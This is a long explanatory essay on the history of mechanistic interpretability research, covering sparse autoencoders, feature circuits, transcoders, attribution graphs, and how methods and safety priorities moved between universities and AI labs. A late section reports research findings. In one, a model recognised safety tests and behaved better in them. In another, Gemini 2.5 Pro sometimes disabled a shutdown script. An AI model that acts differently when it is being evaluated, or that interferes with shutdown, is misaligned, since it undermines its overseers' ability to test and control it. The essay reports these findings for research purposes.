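In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives the labs' most direct answer. He argues that interpretability suits academics because it resembles basic science and much of it needs little computing. He would like more people to enter a field his company recruits from, but the paper by Arora, Wu and their colleagues supports his argument.

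Anthropic showed that one of its own models works out the capital of the state containing Dallas by first arriving at Texas and then at Austin. Arora and colleagues found a similar circuit in the 8-billion-parameter version of the open model Llama 3.1, which is small by the labs' standards. In this circuit, small groups of neurons represent the intermediate steps.

Arora and colleagues also did not use SAEs or transcoders, which most people had thought necessary. Earlier studies had usually measured the output of a layer's processing block, after the model has combined its neurons' activations. Arora and colleagues measured the neurons before that step, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They then used a faster and more accurate method to estimate each neuron's contribution to an answer.

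To check a circuit, they fixed everything outside it at its average activity and measured how much of the model's behaviour survived. The test was whether the model still preferred the right verb in phrases such as "the parents are":

faithfulness = (circuit − baseline) / (full model − baseline)

Faithfulness measures how much of the full model's gap in score between the right verb and the wrong one the circuit reproduces, relative to a baseline model with every neuron fixed at its average. If the full model scores "are" 4 points above "is", the baseline 0 points and the circuit 3.8, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.95. With about 200 neurons, the team got a faithfulness close to 1, as good as circuits built from SAE features, without having to train an SAE.

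This work questioned whether one of the labs' favourite tools was needed, so it did not simply follow them. The team adapted code that Marks and his co-authors had released for an earlier study, and repeated its comparison on Google's open Gemma 2 models with DeepMind's public SAEs. But it took the Dallas problem from Anthropic, so the lab still influenced which question the team asked. Nobody outside a lab can check whether the same method works on Claude or Gemini.

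Uploads to Hugging Face, a site where people share models and data, have tripled since 2023, according to Stanford HAI. Some universities are also building open resources of their own. Schneier on Security's *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future* (2026) praises Swiss institutions for jointly developing AI as a public good, and advises universities to pursue similar projects instead of trying to match company salaries.

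University researchers also still write many of the documents that propose what the field should do next. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* had at least five authors from Anthropic and DeepMind, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a newer review of interpretability for AI safety, has 27 authors and lists only one, Belinda Li, at a frontier lab. Li is listed at both MIT and Anthropic.

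### Credit for earlier academic work

Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that two separate communities ended up studying the same thing. Researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science concerned with human language, were analysing the insides of language models by 2016. They started a workshop on the subject, BlackboxNLP, in 2018, and their field's main conference added an interpretability track in 2020.

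Chris Olah introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020, while working on models that classify images. He wanted to distinguish his work from the usual method, which highlighted the pixels that mattered most to a model's answer. Tracing circuits was new in research on image models, but when Olah and others moved to Anthropic and began studying language models in 2021, they entered a field that already had its own researchers, methods and arguments.

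Many of the people who followed them came from outside language research or even outside machine learning, often because they feared that AI could threaten humanity's existence. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared results on forums, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed formal publication because they thought it would speed up the development of dangerous AI. Academics and the newcomers saw little of each other's work. Popular introductions to mechanistic interpretability often began their history of language models in 2021 or 2022.

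When the newcomers started publishing at conferences, academics complained. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, wrote that one paper ignored about five years of relevant research. Jacob Andreas of MIT joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". The complaint is partly about fairness, since academics need citations to get jobs and grants. But researchers who ignore old papers also miss the mistakes that earlier researchers made. By 2019 language researchers had found that some probes seemed to extract more information from random representations than from a trained model's, and had learned to insist on proper comparisons. Kantamneni and Engels learned a similar lesson with SAE probes several years later.

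Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT, made a similar criticism from inside the safety community when he discussed his "Engineer's Interpretability Sequence" blog posts on AXRP (2023). He had often heard safety researchers advise newcomers to start projects instead of reading much, and he thought this left them with blind spots. He had co-written a survey of interpretability with 21 subsections on different lines of research. Only one was about circuits, and only four drew largely on work by the safety community.

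Casper's main example was superposition. Academics had studied entangled representations, in which neurons mix several concepts, since at least 2012, and a 2016 paper on words with several meanings had already used the term "superposition". Casper thought the early papers by Olah and his colleagues engaged too little with this research, although he found a later one much more thorough. Because the two groups used different names for the same problem, a student who searched for only one name would miss work that used the other.

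Some readers objected that Casper was too quick to call work reinvention. They said that putting an old problem in new terms can be useful, and that science has often advanced through toy examples that seemed to add little. Amodei credits the 2016 paper with the basic idea of superposition. He says Anthropic added a theoretical case for it and the realisation that it would be a central problem in language models. This division of credit seems fair, but he made it in a footnote nine years after the paper came out.

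Amodei also thinks academics have been hostile to the newcomers. He was concerned by reports that ICML, a major machine-learning conference, had rejected a popular workshop on mechanistic interpretability for "seemingly pretextual" reasons. His account was secondhand, and conferences reject many workshops.

Saphra and Wiegreffe, who both come from the older community, complain of neglect but also credit the newer community with making interpretability popular and bringing in energy and money that academics shouldn't take for granted. Their evidence of neglect is mainly examples and social media posts. Counting how often each group's papers cite the other's earlier work would show how widespread the problem was and whether it has improved.

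Even if the complaint is right, it is an odd argument against movement between universities and labs. The people Saphra and Wiegreffe describe missed the older research because they were never part of the community that produced it. A researcher who moves from a language-processing group to Anthropic brings knowledge of that research, and a lab researcher who becomes a professor has to teach it. More movement might have prevented some of the duplication.

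The two communities now work together more. Saphra, Geva and Hassan Sajjad, who was studying individual neurons in language models by 2019, co-wrote Barez and colleagues' review with people from safety organisations and start-ups. In 2024 Saphra and Wiegreffe warned that the safety community might one day lose interest in mechanistic interpretability, and that many of its researchers and some of its money would then go elsewhere. They expected others to carry on out of curiosity. If the labs had lost interest too, most of the jobs for those people would have to be at universities.

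## Whether methods moved with people or with papers and software

Saphra and Wiegreffe's complaint suggests that researchers can overlook published methods. If so, some methods may spread only when people who know them move, and a lab that hires an academic might learn something it would never have picked up from the academic's papers. Dates can help test this, because a method that reached an institution before its developers did can't have arrived through their move.

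The test can show that newcomers didn't introduce a method, but it can't prove that they did. Even when the researchers arrived first, their new colleagues might have learned the method from a paper. Public documents show only that a team was using a method by a certain date, and the team may have started months earlier. If the method came before the researchers, an earlier start would only widen the gap, so that finding still holds. But someone who arrives after a method can still make it work much better, so it matters what newcomers did as well as when they came.

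Researchers have left enough dated documents to apply the test to sparse autoencoders, feature circuits and transcoders.

### Sparse autoencoders before Bricken and Cunningham

In 1996 the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field were trying to explain why many cells in the brain's visual cortex respond to edges at particular angles. They had a computer learn patterns it could use to rebuild small patches of natural photographs, with only a few patterns for each patch. The learned patterns looked much like the edges that the cells respond to. This approach, called sparse coding, is a form of dictionary learning.

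Olshausen later worked with Yun, Chen and LeCun to apply dictionary learning to language models. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) recommends their paper for the many interpretable features it recovered. So one of the method's inventors had already helped bring it from neuroscience to language models outside the labs.

Anthropic had been considering dictionary learning since at least September 2022, when *Toy Models of Superposition* described it as one way to recover features from superposition. Most of the paper's authors worked at Anthropic, but they also included Martin Wattenberg, by then a professor at Harvard. Trenton Bricken didn't join Anthropic until January 2023, so he can't have introduced the idea there. But he was unusually well prepared for it, because during his doctorate he had visited the Berkeley centre that Olshausen directs.

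By May 2023 Bricken was first author of the team's notes on the project. The team had been testing older forms of dictionary learning, in which a program searches separately for the best combination of patterns for each record of activity. An SAE instead learns one quick calculation that it applies to every record. Tom Henighan and Chris Olah worried that the older methods might solve a subtly different problem from the one they cared about. They thought this was a reason to favour the kind of SAE that Lee Sharkey and colleagues had already tried elsewhere. They hesitated mainly because SAEs were more fragile and more sensitive to their training settings.

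Sharkey's group had also sent comments on the Anthropic team's plans. The team used a score the group had devised to check whether a method recovers the right features when those features are already known. Anthropic therefore learned about SAEs at least partly from outsiders, through a report and correspondence, without hiring them.

Hoagy Cunningham, a MATS fellow, worked with Sharkey on the next stage. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) used SAEs to look for the directions in which a model stores its features. At about the same time, on 4 October 2023, Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) described many interpretable features extracted from a one-layer model. Cunningham did not co-author the Anthropic paper, but he co-authored the company's April 2024 notes. He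 therefore probably joined between those dates, after Anthropic had published its own SAE results.

The choice of where in the model to train an SAE is harder to date. In January 2024 Anthropic described features from an eight-layer model's MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), the part of each layer that processes one token at a time. In March it used an SAE trained on the residual stream, the running total to which every part of the model adds its output, and cited Cunningham's paper for this choice. Cunningham joined at some point in the same six months, so he may have recommended it in person, but his colleagues could also have read about it.

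### What Anthropic published about training them

Papers often leave out the practical details that make a method work, and a new employee would be most likely to bring those details. In April 2024, however, Anthropic published much of its training method at the time, including starting values, learning rates and the loss (the quantity that training is meant to minimize).

An SAE takes in a record of activity, x, and calculates how active each feature is. It then multiplies each activation, f, by that feature's decoder vector, d, and adds up the results to get a rebuilt record, x̂. For one record, the loss is:

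loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + …)

The first term is the squared error in the rebuilt record. The second is the penalty on activity, where ‖d‖ is the length of a decoder vector and λ sets the penalty's weight. Training minimises the average loss over all records.

Suppose x is (2, 1) and the SAE has two features, with decoder vectors (1, 0) and (0, 2). Their lengths are 1 and 2. Activations of 2 and 0.5 would rebuild the record perfectly. If λ is 0.2, the loss is then:

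0 + 0.2 × (2 × 1 + 0.5 × 2) = 0.6

Slightly lower activations of 1.9 and 0.45 give a rebuilt record of (1.9, 0.9). The squared error rises to 0.02, but the penalty falls to 0.56, so the loss is only 0.58. Training would therefore move toward the slightly wrong answer. Researchers call this shrinkage, and the team listed it as something they still had to improve.

The example also shows why the penalty includes the lengths of the decoder vectors. If it counted only the activations, the SAE could reduce the penalty without changing the rebuilt record by doubling the second decoder vector to (0, 4) and halving that feature's activation. In 2023 the team prevented this by fixing every decoder vector's length at 1. The 2024 version lets the lengths vary but multiplies each activation by its decoder vector's length in the penalty, so this rescaling leaves the penalty unchanged.

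The team suggested a λ of 5 as a reasonable default for records rescaled in a particular way. With these settings, fewer than 1% of features were "dead" at the end of training, meaning they had not activated for 10 million samples. The earlier recipe had often produced many dead features in large SAEs. The team also admitted that it chose the initial length of the decoder vectors in an "unprincipled way", a kind of detail that researchers more often share in conversation.

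Bricken probably brought Anthropic skill and experience more than a method. Emmanuel Ameisen, who joined Anthropic's interpretability team after fine-tuning the company's commercial models, said in Latent Space's *The Utility of Interpretability* that having an idea is often easier than carrying it out. He thought the most productive researchers were the ones who could test their ideas quickly. Bricken was listed first on the 2023 paper, which fits this explanation, but he shared the core work with four colleagues, and author lists don't show who solved which problem.

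Cunningham's contribution is less clear. By May 2024 he had co-authored *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024), which reported SAE features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a far larger model than the one-layer network studied the previous autumn. He had already built SAEs, so he would have needed less training than most new employees. But the published work doesn't identify any technique that Anthropic could have got only by hiring him.

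Anthropic kept using SAEs long after DeepMind's team had moved most of its effort elsewhere. In notes from June 2026, Anthropic described them as a valuable tool for studying safety-relevant behaviour and published work by its Fellows Program members on a new variant.

### How to find a feature circuit

Anthropic's recipe also spread in the other direction, to universities, through a paper that researchers could follow without having worked at Anthropic. In March 2024, Marks, Rager and colleagues wrote in *Sparse Feature Circuits* that they had closely followed Bricken's paper in training their own SAEs. Samuel Marks, David Bau and Aaron Mueller were at Northeastern, Eric Michaud was at MIT, Yonatan Belinkov was at the Technion and Can Rager was independent.

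The circuits in most earlier studies consisted of large components, such as whole MLPs, each of which has many functions. Marks and his co-authors wanted circuits made of single features, so they trained SAEs at several points in every layer of Pythia-70M, a small open model. The SAEs missed between 1% and 15% of the variation in the model's activity. The team treated this missing portion as extra parts of the model, called error terms, so that the features and error terms added up to the real activity.

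They then needed to find which features mattered for a task. Suppose the task is to choose a verb that agrees with its subject. The researchers give the model two prompts, "The teacher" and "The teachers", and measure how strongly it prefers "are" to "is". They can replace one feature's activation on the first prompt with its activation on the second and see how the preference changes. If it changes a lot, the feature matters for the task.

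Doing this separately for every feature would take far too long. A shortcut called attribution patching estimates all the effects at once:

effect ≈ slope × (new activation − old activation)

The slope is how quickly the model's preference changes as the feature becomes more active. If the slope is 0.5 and the activation rises from 0 to 4, the estimated effect is 2. The researchers need to run the model only twice and calculate the slopes once. The estimate can be poor if the slope changes between the two activations, so the team used a slower version that measures the slope at ten points between them. They kept the features, and the connections between features, whose effects were above a chosen threshold.

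Fewer than 100 features and error terms accounted for most of the model's performance on the grammar tasks, while circuits made from neurons needed about 1,500 of them to account for half. The comparison favors the features because one error term can contain much more information than one neuron. Performance fell sharply when the team left out the residual stream's error terms.

The circuits that were easiest to read explained less of the model's behaviour. In one case study, the team studied how the model handles phrases such as "the athlete that the managers like", where another noun comes between the subject and its verb. They raised the threshold to get a circuit of 86 parts, few enough to label by hand. It suggested a sensible procedure, in which the model detects whether the main subject is singular or plural and carries this information to the end of the intervening clause. But the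 circuit's faithfulness, the measure that Arora and colleagues later used for their neuron circuits, was only 0.21, so most of the behaviour remained unexplained.

### Removing gender from a job classifier

The team also used feature circuits to correct a classifier that relied on irrelevant information. They trained it to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, but every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so it could do well in training by detecting gender. Marks and his colleagues found a circuit of 67 features behind its decisions, read examples of text that activated each one, and removed 55 that they judged irrelevant to the person's job. They called the technique SHIFT.

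They tested each version on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, which should be about 50% if the classifier ignores gender. The last column gives its accuracy on whichever of the four groups it classified worst.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
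| After removing 55 features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After removing them and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

After retraining, the corrected classifier was almost as good as one trained on balanced data, although the team trained it only on the original biased examples. The same approach failed with neurons because the researchers could interpret almost none of them. The problem was deliberately simple and the model was very small, but the result showed that researchers could use a feature circuit to fix a fault without data that exposed it.

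### Whether feature circuits reached Anthropic with Marks

In March 2024, the month the paper came out, Anthropic published a similar way to find important features. Joshua Batson, Brian Chen and Andy Jones gave an 18-layer model a single prompt, "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". For each feature active on "Jordan", they multiplied its activation by its estimated influence on the model's preference for "basketball" over "golf". The highest-scoring feature responded to texts containing words such as "layup" and "point guard". They then looked for the parts of the model that turned this feature into an answer.

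Marks had almost certainly not yet joined Anthropic a month later, when the company reviewed his paper. By then it had its own version of the method. The reviewers praised the paper but thought the circuits left part of the model's behaviour unexplained. They also noticed that one circuit contained many similar features for "she" or "her", which made them wonder whether SAEs, which describe a model's activity concisely, were equally good at describing its computation.

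Marks's move can't explain how feature circuits reached Anthropic, because the company had already learned from his paper how the method worked. He and his coauthors had also publicly released their code, data and SAEs. Nothing published shows that he brought a technique for finding feature circuits that the paper lacked.

However, a researcher had earlier taken the method out of Anthropic while it was still unpublished. Neel Nanda had developed attribution patching with several researchers there. According to Anthropic, he described it in a post some time later, and his former collaborators were pleased to see it written up. Until then, outsiders would have had trouble learning about it without knowing someone involved, although Olah and others had used a related technique on image models. Marks and his co-authors credited Nanda's write-up.

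Marks's group also got help directly from other researchers. Logan Riggs, a co-author of Cunningham's SAE paper, helped them train their SAEs without taking a job at Northeastern. Nanda, Stephen Casper and others discussed the ideas behind the classifier experiment with them. On the project's web page, Marks and colleagues say that a bracket-matching algorithm in Cunningham's paper inspired their work.

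The method soon spread further through collaboration. Michael Hanna, a doctoral student at the University of Amsterdam, worked with Mueller to study how models handle sentences with more than one possible reading. In a sentence that begins "After the politician signed the bill", for instance, "the bill" might be what the politician signed or the start of a new clause. Hanna and Mueller used feature circuits to find which features favoured each reading. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, including Marks and Nanda, adapted SHIFT into a test of SAE quality, with a language model deciding which features to remove. Rager had also worked on the paper that introduced SHIFT, so the method moved partly with a person, though through a joint project rather than a change of employer.

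### Who published transcoders first

The dates support Nanda's claim that his MATS students wrote the first paper on transcoders. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda published *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* in June 2024, nine months before Anthropic's papers appeared in March 2025. The students had posted their first public account, *Transcoders enable fine-grained interpretable circuit analysis for language models*, on 30 April 2024, 11 months before Anthropic's papers.

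But others had described the idea earlier. In January 2024 Anthropic described experiments in which a sparse network predicted a model's activity at one point from its activity at an earlier one. One of the three versions predicted an MLP's output from its input, which is what a transcoder does. Its features were interpretable, though the team couldn't yet say whether they were better or worse than an ordinary SAE's. The team expected the approach to make circuits much easier to study. Marks, Mueller and Li had also described transcoders, calling them "MLP stretchers", in the instructions for their SAE software at Northeastern.

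Jacob Dunefsky and his co-authors credited both groups. They also thanked Joshua Batson, one of the researchers behind the January experiments, for a conversation that inspired them to investigate transcoders. Dunefsky was at Yale and Philippe Chlenski at Columbia, so an idea from a lab reached two university students partly through a conversation. Nanda's claim is correct about papers, but readers could take it to mean that Anthropic took the idea from his students, which the January notes rule out.

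The students contributed a thorough test and a way to use transcoders to trace circuits. With SAEs, a researcher can see which features are active before and after an MLP, but the MLP between them responds differently to each input. A connection found on one prompt may not hold on another. If a transcoder replaces the MLP, the direct contribution of an earlier feature to a later one on the same token is simply:

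contribution = z × (d · e)

Here z is the earlier feature's activation on the current prompt, d is its decoder vector, and e is the later feature's encoder vector, the list of weights that determines what activates it. The product d · e measures how strongly the two features are connected and is the same for every prompt. If d · e is 0.5, the contribution is 1.5 when z is 3 and zero when the earlier feature is inactive.

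To see whether this worked, the students chose features at random and tried to work out what each one did without looking at any text that activated it. One feature in GPT-2 small, an old open model, drew on earlier features for opening brackets, surnames, years and semicolons. The students guessed that it responded to semicolons in lists of academic citations, such as those in brackets in a scientific paper. They then checked the text that activated it and found that they were right.

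They also compared 50 features from a transcoder with 50 from an SAE, without knowing which was which. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features, a difference too small to mean much. In models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders were at least as good as SAEs at combining accuracy with few active features. But the team had tuned the learning rate on transcoders and used the same rate for SAEs, which may have put the SAEs at a disadvantage.

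Training one transcoder took about half an hour to three and a half hours on a single processor. Yale provided the computing, and the students had research grants. A small academic team could therefore easily pursue an idea that a lab had described but not fully explored.

### Attribution graphs

Anthropic's 2025 papers used cross-layer transcoders. An ordinary transcoder imitates one MLP. A cross-layer transcoder, as Goodfire explains, takes in the input to the MLP at each layer and predicts the output of that MLP and of every later one, so a feature found in layer 3 can contribute directly to layer 10. With ordinary transcoders, the same concept might appear as a separate feature in several layers, making the circuit longer and harder to read.

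In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues built a replacement model, a copy of an 18-layer language model with a cross-layer transcoder in place of its MLPs. They then drew an attribution graph for a given prompt, showing which features contributed to which others and to the output. In the Dallas example, the graph can show features for Texas contributing to the answer "Austin". Because the replacement model only approximates the original, researchers have to check the graph by changing features and seeing whether the original model's answer changes as expected.

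All four people who wrote Anthropic's January 2024 notes on transcoders also helped write *Circuit Tracing*, but Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda did not. The idea had stayed with the same people inside Anthropic for more than a year. Cunningham and Bricken were also authors, as was a new colleague, Wes Gurnee, who had just finished his doctorate at MIT. Gurnee can't have brought transcoders with him, since the team was testing them a year before he submitted his thesis. He may have contributed his experience with other ways of looking for features, but the author list doesn't show how.

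These first graphs showed what the model's MLPs did but not why its attention mechanism moved information from one word to another. Dunefsky and his co-authors had also set this problem aside in 2024. Anthropic's researchers later introduced a way to break down attention as well, in an article in the company's Transformer Circuits Thread.

### How the tools reached outsiders

On 29 May 2025, about two months after publishing the papers, Anthropic released software for making attribution graphs on open models. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), two members of its Fellows Program, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, wrote the library, with Ameisen and Jack Lindsey as mentors. Decode Research, which runs the interpretability website Neuronpedia, built an interface for making graphs in a web browser. Users can also modify features and see how the model's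 answer changes.

The graphs Anthropic released for Gemma used transcoders that Google DeepMind had trained and published, so Anthropic could build on that work without anyone moving between the companies.

Hanna's part in the project is the best example in these three histories of a person carrying expertise in both directions. Before the fellowship, he had studied how GPT-2 small predicts that a war beginning in 1737 will end in a later year. Dunefsky and his co-authors later tested transcoders on the same behaviour. Hanna had also written software for finding circuits made of larger components. In his research plan, *Fellowship Proposal*, he explained that training SAEs was expensive, technically difficult and sensitive to settings that researchers often documented poorly. He wanted to make feature circuits usable by people who couldn't train their own SAEs.

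Hanna therefore arrived at Anthropic with experience of building research software for outsiders, and helped produce a library that let them use the company's latest method. He didn't have to leave his university to do this. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), which describes the finished library, lists him at the University of Amsterdam and his three co-authors at Anthropic. A skilled reader could have built such a library from the papers alone, but the fellows saved other groups the work, and they could ask the method's inventors for help when something went wrong.

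Other organisations took up the method quickly. That summer, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, Decode and the non-profit research group EleutherAI jointly replicated and extended the attribution graph research. In August 2025 Neuronpedia announced a new version of the library, with cross-layer transcoders and code for training them. Goodfire separately reproduced the approach on a simple mechanism. Its researchers thought their results supported the method, but they also saw hints that different sparse networks might break down the same computation in different ways.

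None of the five organisations in the joint project was a university. The clearest academic connection to the tools is the Amsterdam group of Hanna, one of the project's main contributors. The library is free to use, so other university groups may well have used it without anyone at Anthropic knowing, which makes published collaborations a poor way to count them.

### What shared software carries

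Much of this research would have been slower without general-purpose software. TransformerLens, which Nanda and Joseph Bloom released in 2022, lets researchers load an open language model and record and change its internal activity as it runs, without writing separate code for each model. SAELens, which Bloom also developed, helps them train and study SAEs. Dunefsky and his co-authors used both tools.

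Nanda's experience at Anthropic may have influenced how he designed TransformerLens. If so, anyone who used the library benefited from his time at the company, including people who had never met him. Software therefore spreads methods more efficiently than job moves do, because hundreds of groups could use a good library, while a researcher who moves from a lab to a university teaches their skills to a few students.

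TransformerLens gives users access to a model's activity but leaves them to decide what to look for and how to test it. The Anthropic fellows' library performs a particular kind of analysis, so someone who has read little about transcoders can still produce a graph. Its users therefore pick up more of Anthropic's method, but perhaps also more of its assumptions. A student who can make a graph in a few minutes may not know when the replacement model is a poor copy of the original.

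Several university groups have released software too. Marks, Mueller and Li shared their SAE training code. NNsight, co-written by Bau, Marks, Mueller, Rager and others, gives researchers free access to a computing cluster to study the internals of large open models. Hanna planned to make the circuit-tracing library work with NNsight, which would let a student without a suitable computer use a method from Anthropic on equipment shared by universities.

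Ameisen told Latent Space that interpretability is easier to enter than many fields because people can do useful work with open models, sometimes on a laptop. This is true of all three methods, at least on small models, but not of the largest SAEs and transcoders, such as those in Gemma Scope 2.

Even with good software, researchers wanted to talk to the people who wrote it. Dunefsky and his co-authors, for example, thanked Bloom for advice on using and extending SAELens. Libraries also need people to maintain them. In April 2026, almost a year after the circuit-tracing tools were first released, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced updates to them in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*. By then, the tools could also handle attention.

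## Whether research priorities and safety motives moved with people

A student can learn to trace circuits from a software library, but motives and priorities are harder to pick up that way. A motive is a researcher's reason for doing the work, such as fear of an AI catastrophe, and a priority is what the researcher decides to study next. The two can change separately. For example, Neel Nanda has wanted to make AI safer since before he worked at a frontier lab, but he has changed his mind about which research will help.

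### Three explanations for a safety focus

A student who studied grammar in language models at a university might go on to study deception at a lab. She may have worried about AI for years and joined the lab for that reason. A mentor or manager may have persuaded her that deception mattered more than grammar. Or researchers everywhere may have taken up deception at about that time, in which case she would probably have studied it even if she had stayed at her university.

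Dates can help separate these explanations, as they did with methods. If a researcher wrote about AI risk before meeting anyone from a lab, her concern did not begin with those meetings. If her topics changed soon after she met a mentor, while similar students without that mentor carried on as before, the mentor probably influenced her. If those students' topics changed at the same time as hers, the cause was more likely something they all shared, such as new models or funding.

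Nanda was concerned about AI safety before he joined Anthropic. He had already done three AI safety internships, and he told 80,000 Hours that he couldn't really imagine wanting a career that didn't involve helping AI go better. Samuel Marks also became concerned before he worked at Anthropic. He joined MATS in 2022, while he was still a doctoral student in pure mathematics, and his mentor there may have strengthened his concern.

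Selection makes a mentor's influence on most people hard to measure. MATS mainly looks for people already heading into AI safety, so many participants presumably share their mentors' motives before they meet. They are less likely to arrive with firm views about which experiments to run, so mentors have more room to influence those views.

### How mentors and employers pass on priorities

Mentors' pitches largely determine what fellows in the Anthropic Fellows Program can work on. Anthropic wants projects that fit its overall research priorities, and it says its interpretability research is meant to make more targeted interventions and safety measures possible. Fellows can choose among the pitches and reshape one, but a fellow who wanted to spend four months on how models learn grammar would need a mentor who had pitched something similar.

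Nanda gives applicants more choice, since they pick their own problem for the 12-hour task. But in August 2025 he told them he would be more excited about problems that matched his interests, and supplied a long list. He said he was now fairly pessimistic about complete reverse-engineering, which means working out everything a model computes. He preferred "model biology", which studies a model's broad properties, and using interpretability for practical tasks. He was still open to basic science but set a higher bar for it. He also welcomed applications that surprised him.

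The applications would be useful evidence because they record what people chose to study before he taught them. Comparing them with the same people's later papers would show how much their interests changed. This comparison would still understate his influence, since applicants had good reason to read his preferences before applying.

Google DeepMind selects for agreement more openly. In an early 2025 recruitment notice for Arthur Conmy's applied team, it said it wanted people who expected to agree broadly with Conmy, Nanda and Rohin Shah about what was worth doing, though it welcomed constructive disagreement. It also wrote that the team's connections through MATS allowed it to "reprioritise some of the community's work", so the team meant to influence what people outside the company studied. Nanda's own change of direction is the best available test of whether it succeeded.

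### Why Nanda's team changed direction

When Nanda entered the field, he hoped researchers might come to understand everything important inside a model. In an early project he worked out how a small network did modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, and found an unexpectedly beautiful algorithm. By 2025 he had become less ambitious. He told 80,000 Hours that he used to see a low chance that interpretability would be an incredibly big deal, and now saw a high chance that it would be a "medium big deal". He no longer thinks it can guarantee that a model isn't deceptive, because researchers will always leave part of the model unexplained, and the deception could be there.

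MATS dates Nanda's growing pessimism to mid-2024. His team spent most of that year on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said he didn't think he had learned much in the first half. The team had been trying to make SAEs reconstruct a model's activations more accurately with few features, but nobody knew what a better score would allow them to do.

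Researchers learned more once they used SAEs for specific tasks. SAEs were good for suggesting explanations when researchers didn't know what was happening. In an exercise led by Marks at Anthropic, for example, teams competed to find a goal that colleagues had hidden in a model. One team with SAEs won so quickly that its member in New York finished before colleagues on the Pacific coast had started work. But when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change, probes and other simple methods usually did better.

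The DeepMind team announced its new approach on 1 December 2025. Smith and colleagues took their main example from Anthropic, which had tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour before release and found a rate of 0%. Unfortunately, the model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well in them. Jack Lindsey's team compared its internal activity on two prompts, one suggesting a test and the other a conversation with a real user:

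v = activity on the test prompt − activity on the real-user prompt

The team then subtracted v from the model's activity during the safety tests. Suppose two numbers describe the activity, and the two prompts give (3, 1) and (1, 1). Then v is their difference, (2, 0), and subtracting it changes a later record of (2.5, 4) to (0.5, 4). This weakens whatever differs between the two prompts and leaves the rest unchanged. In the real model, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

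The result is not conclusive. If v also contained something related to misbehaviour, subtracting it could have made the model act worse for reasons unrelated to the test. Smith and colleagues don't think this happened, but they consider it important to check. They were struck that such a simple method had worked and that SAEs had not outperformed it, despite all the effort researchers had put into them.

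They now start with a long-term aim, such as stopping models from behaving differently in tests, then choose a "proxy task", something they can measure on today's models that should show progress towards that aim. They try the simplest methods first, including ones that don't look inside the model. For example, when Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, they read its written reasoning and found confusion about whether to finish its maths problems or allow the shutdown. Once they told it that shutdown took priority, it always allowed the shutdown.

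For exploratory projects, the DeepMind team tries to decide within two weeks whether an idea is working. It doesn't rule out full reverse-engineering, but it thinks too many researchers prefer open-ended science. It hasn't completely abandoned SAEs either, since DeepMind announced the Gemma Scope 2 tools three weeks later.

### Who persuaded the team

Smith and colleagues say that they have a lot of autonomy, and deny that Google wanted its interpretability researchers to be more useful. They would probably say so either way, but Been Kim runs another interpretability team at DeepMind with quite different interests. In a study led by Kim and Lisa Schut, researchers found chess problems that the company's AlphaZero program could solve and grandmasters couldn't, and then taught the grandmasters a concept that the program had used. It would be strange for Google to allow this project if it were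 forcing all its interpretability researchers to work on safety.

People outside the company also made many of the same arguments first. Smith and colleagues thank Stephen Casper, who urged researchers to test their methods on real problems while he was a doctoral student at MIT, and the academics Jacob Steinhardt and Christopher Potts. They also thank Marks and Lindsey at Anthropic and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research. But they are especially grateful to Shah, Nanda's manager, for being right about many of these points well before they were. So a manager probably did influence the team, along with academics, a rival lab and a non-profit, though it's impossible to tell from a blog post's acknowledgements how much each of them mattered.

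### What Nanda's scholars studied before and after

If Nanda passed his new priorities on to his scholars, their papers should have changed after mid-2024, with a delay while earlier projects finished. The bibliography CSAuthors lists his papers up to October 2025. The table counts each title in the year it first appears, so a paper whose title changed counts twice. For 2025, the table includes only preprints for which the bibliography gives a month.

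| Period | Titles | Titles naming SAEs or closely related tools |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 11 | 0 |
| 2024 | 16 | 8 |
| March–April 2025 | 5 | 3 |
| May–October 2025 | 19 | 0 |

The change is large, and it came when we would expect. In 2023 most of the papers examined small pieces of a model, such as a single attention head or the neurons for a particular phrase. Seven of the 19 latest titles are about models that reason step by step before answering, and others are about models that keep secrets or recognise when they are being tested. ML Anthology's entry *Nanda, Neel* shows the same change, but later. It lists several SAE papers at the 2025 conferences, whose deadlines fall months before publication, but none of Nanda's five papers at ICLR 2026 has SAEs in its title.

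These counts are rough because they include papers by Nanda's DeepMind colleagues as well as his scholars, and because titles don't show which tools the researchers used. The new interests also had some precedent, since his scholars' 2024 paper on refusal was already about a safety problem.

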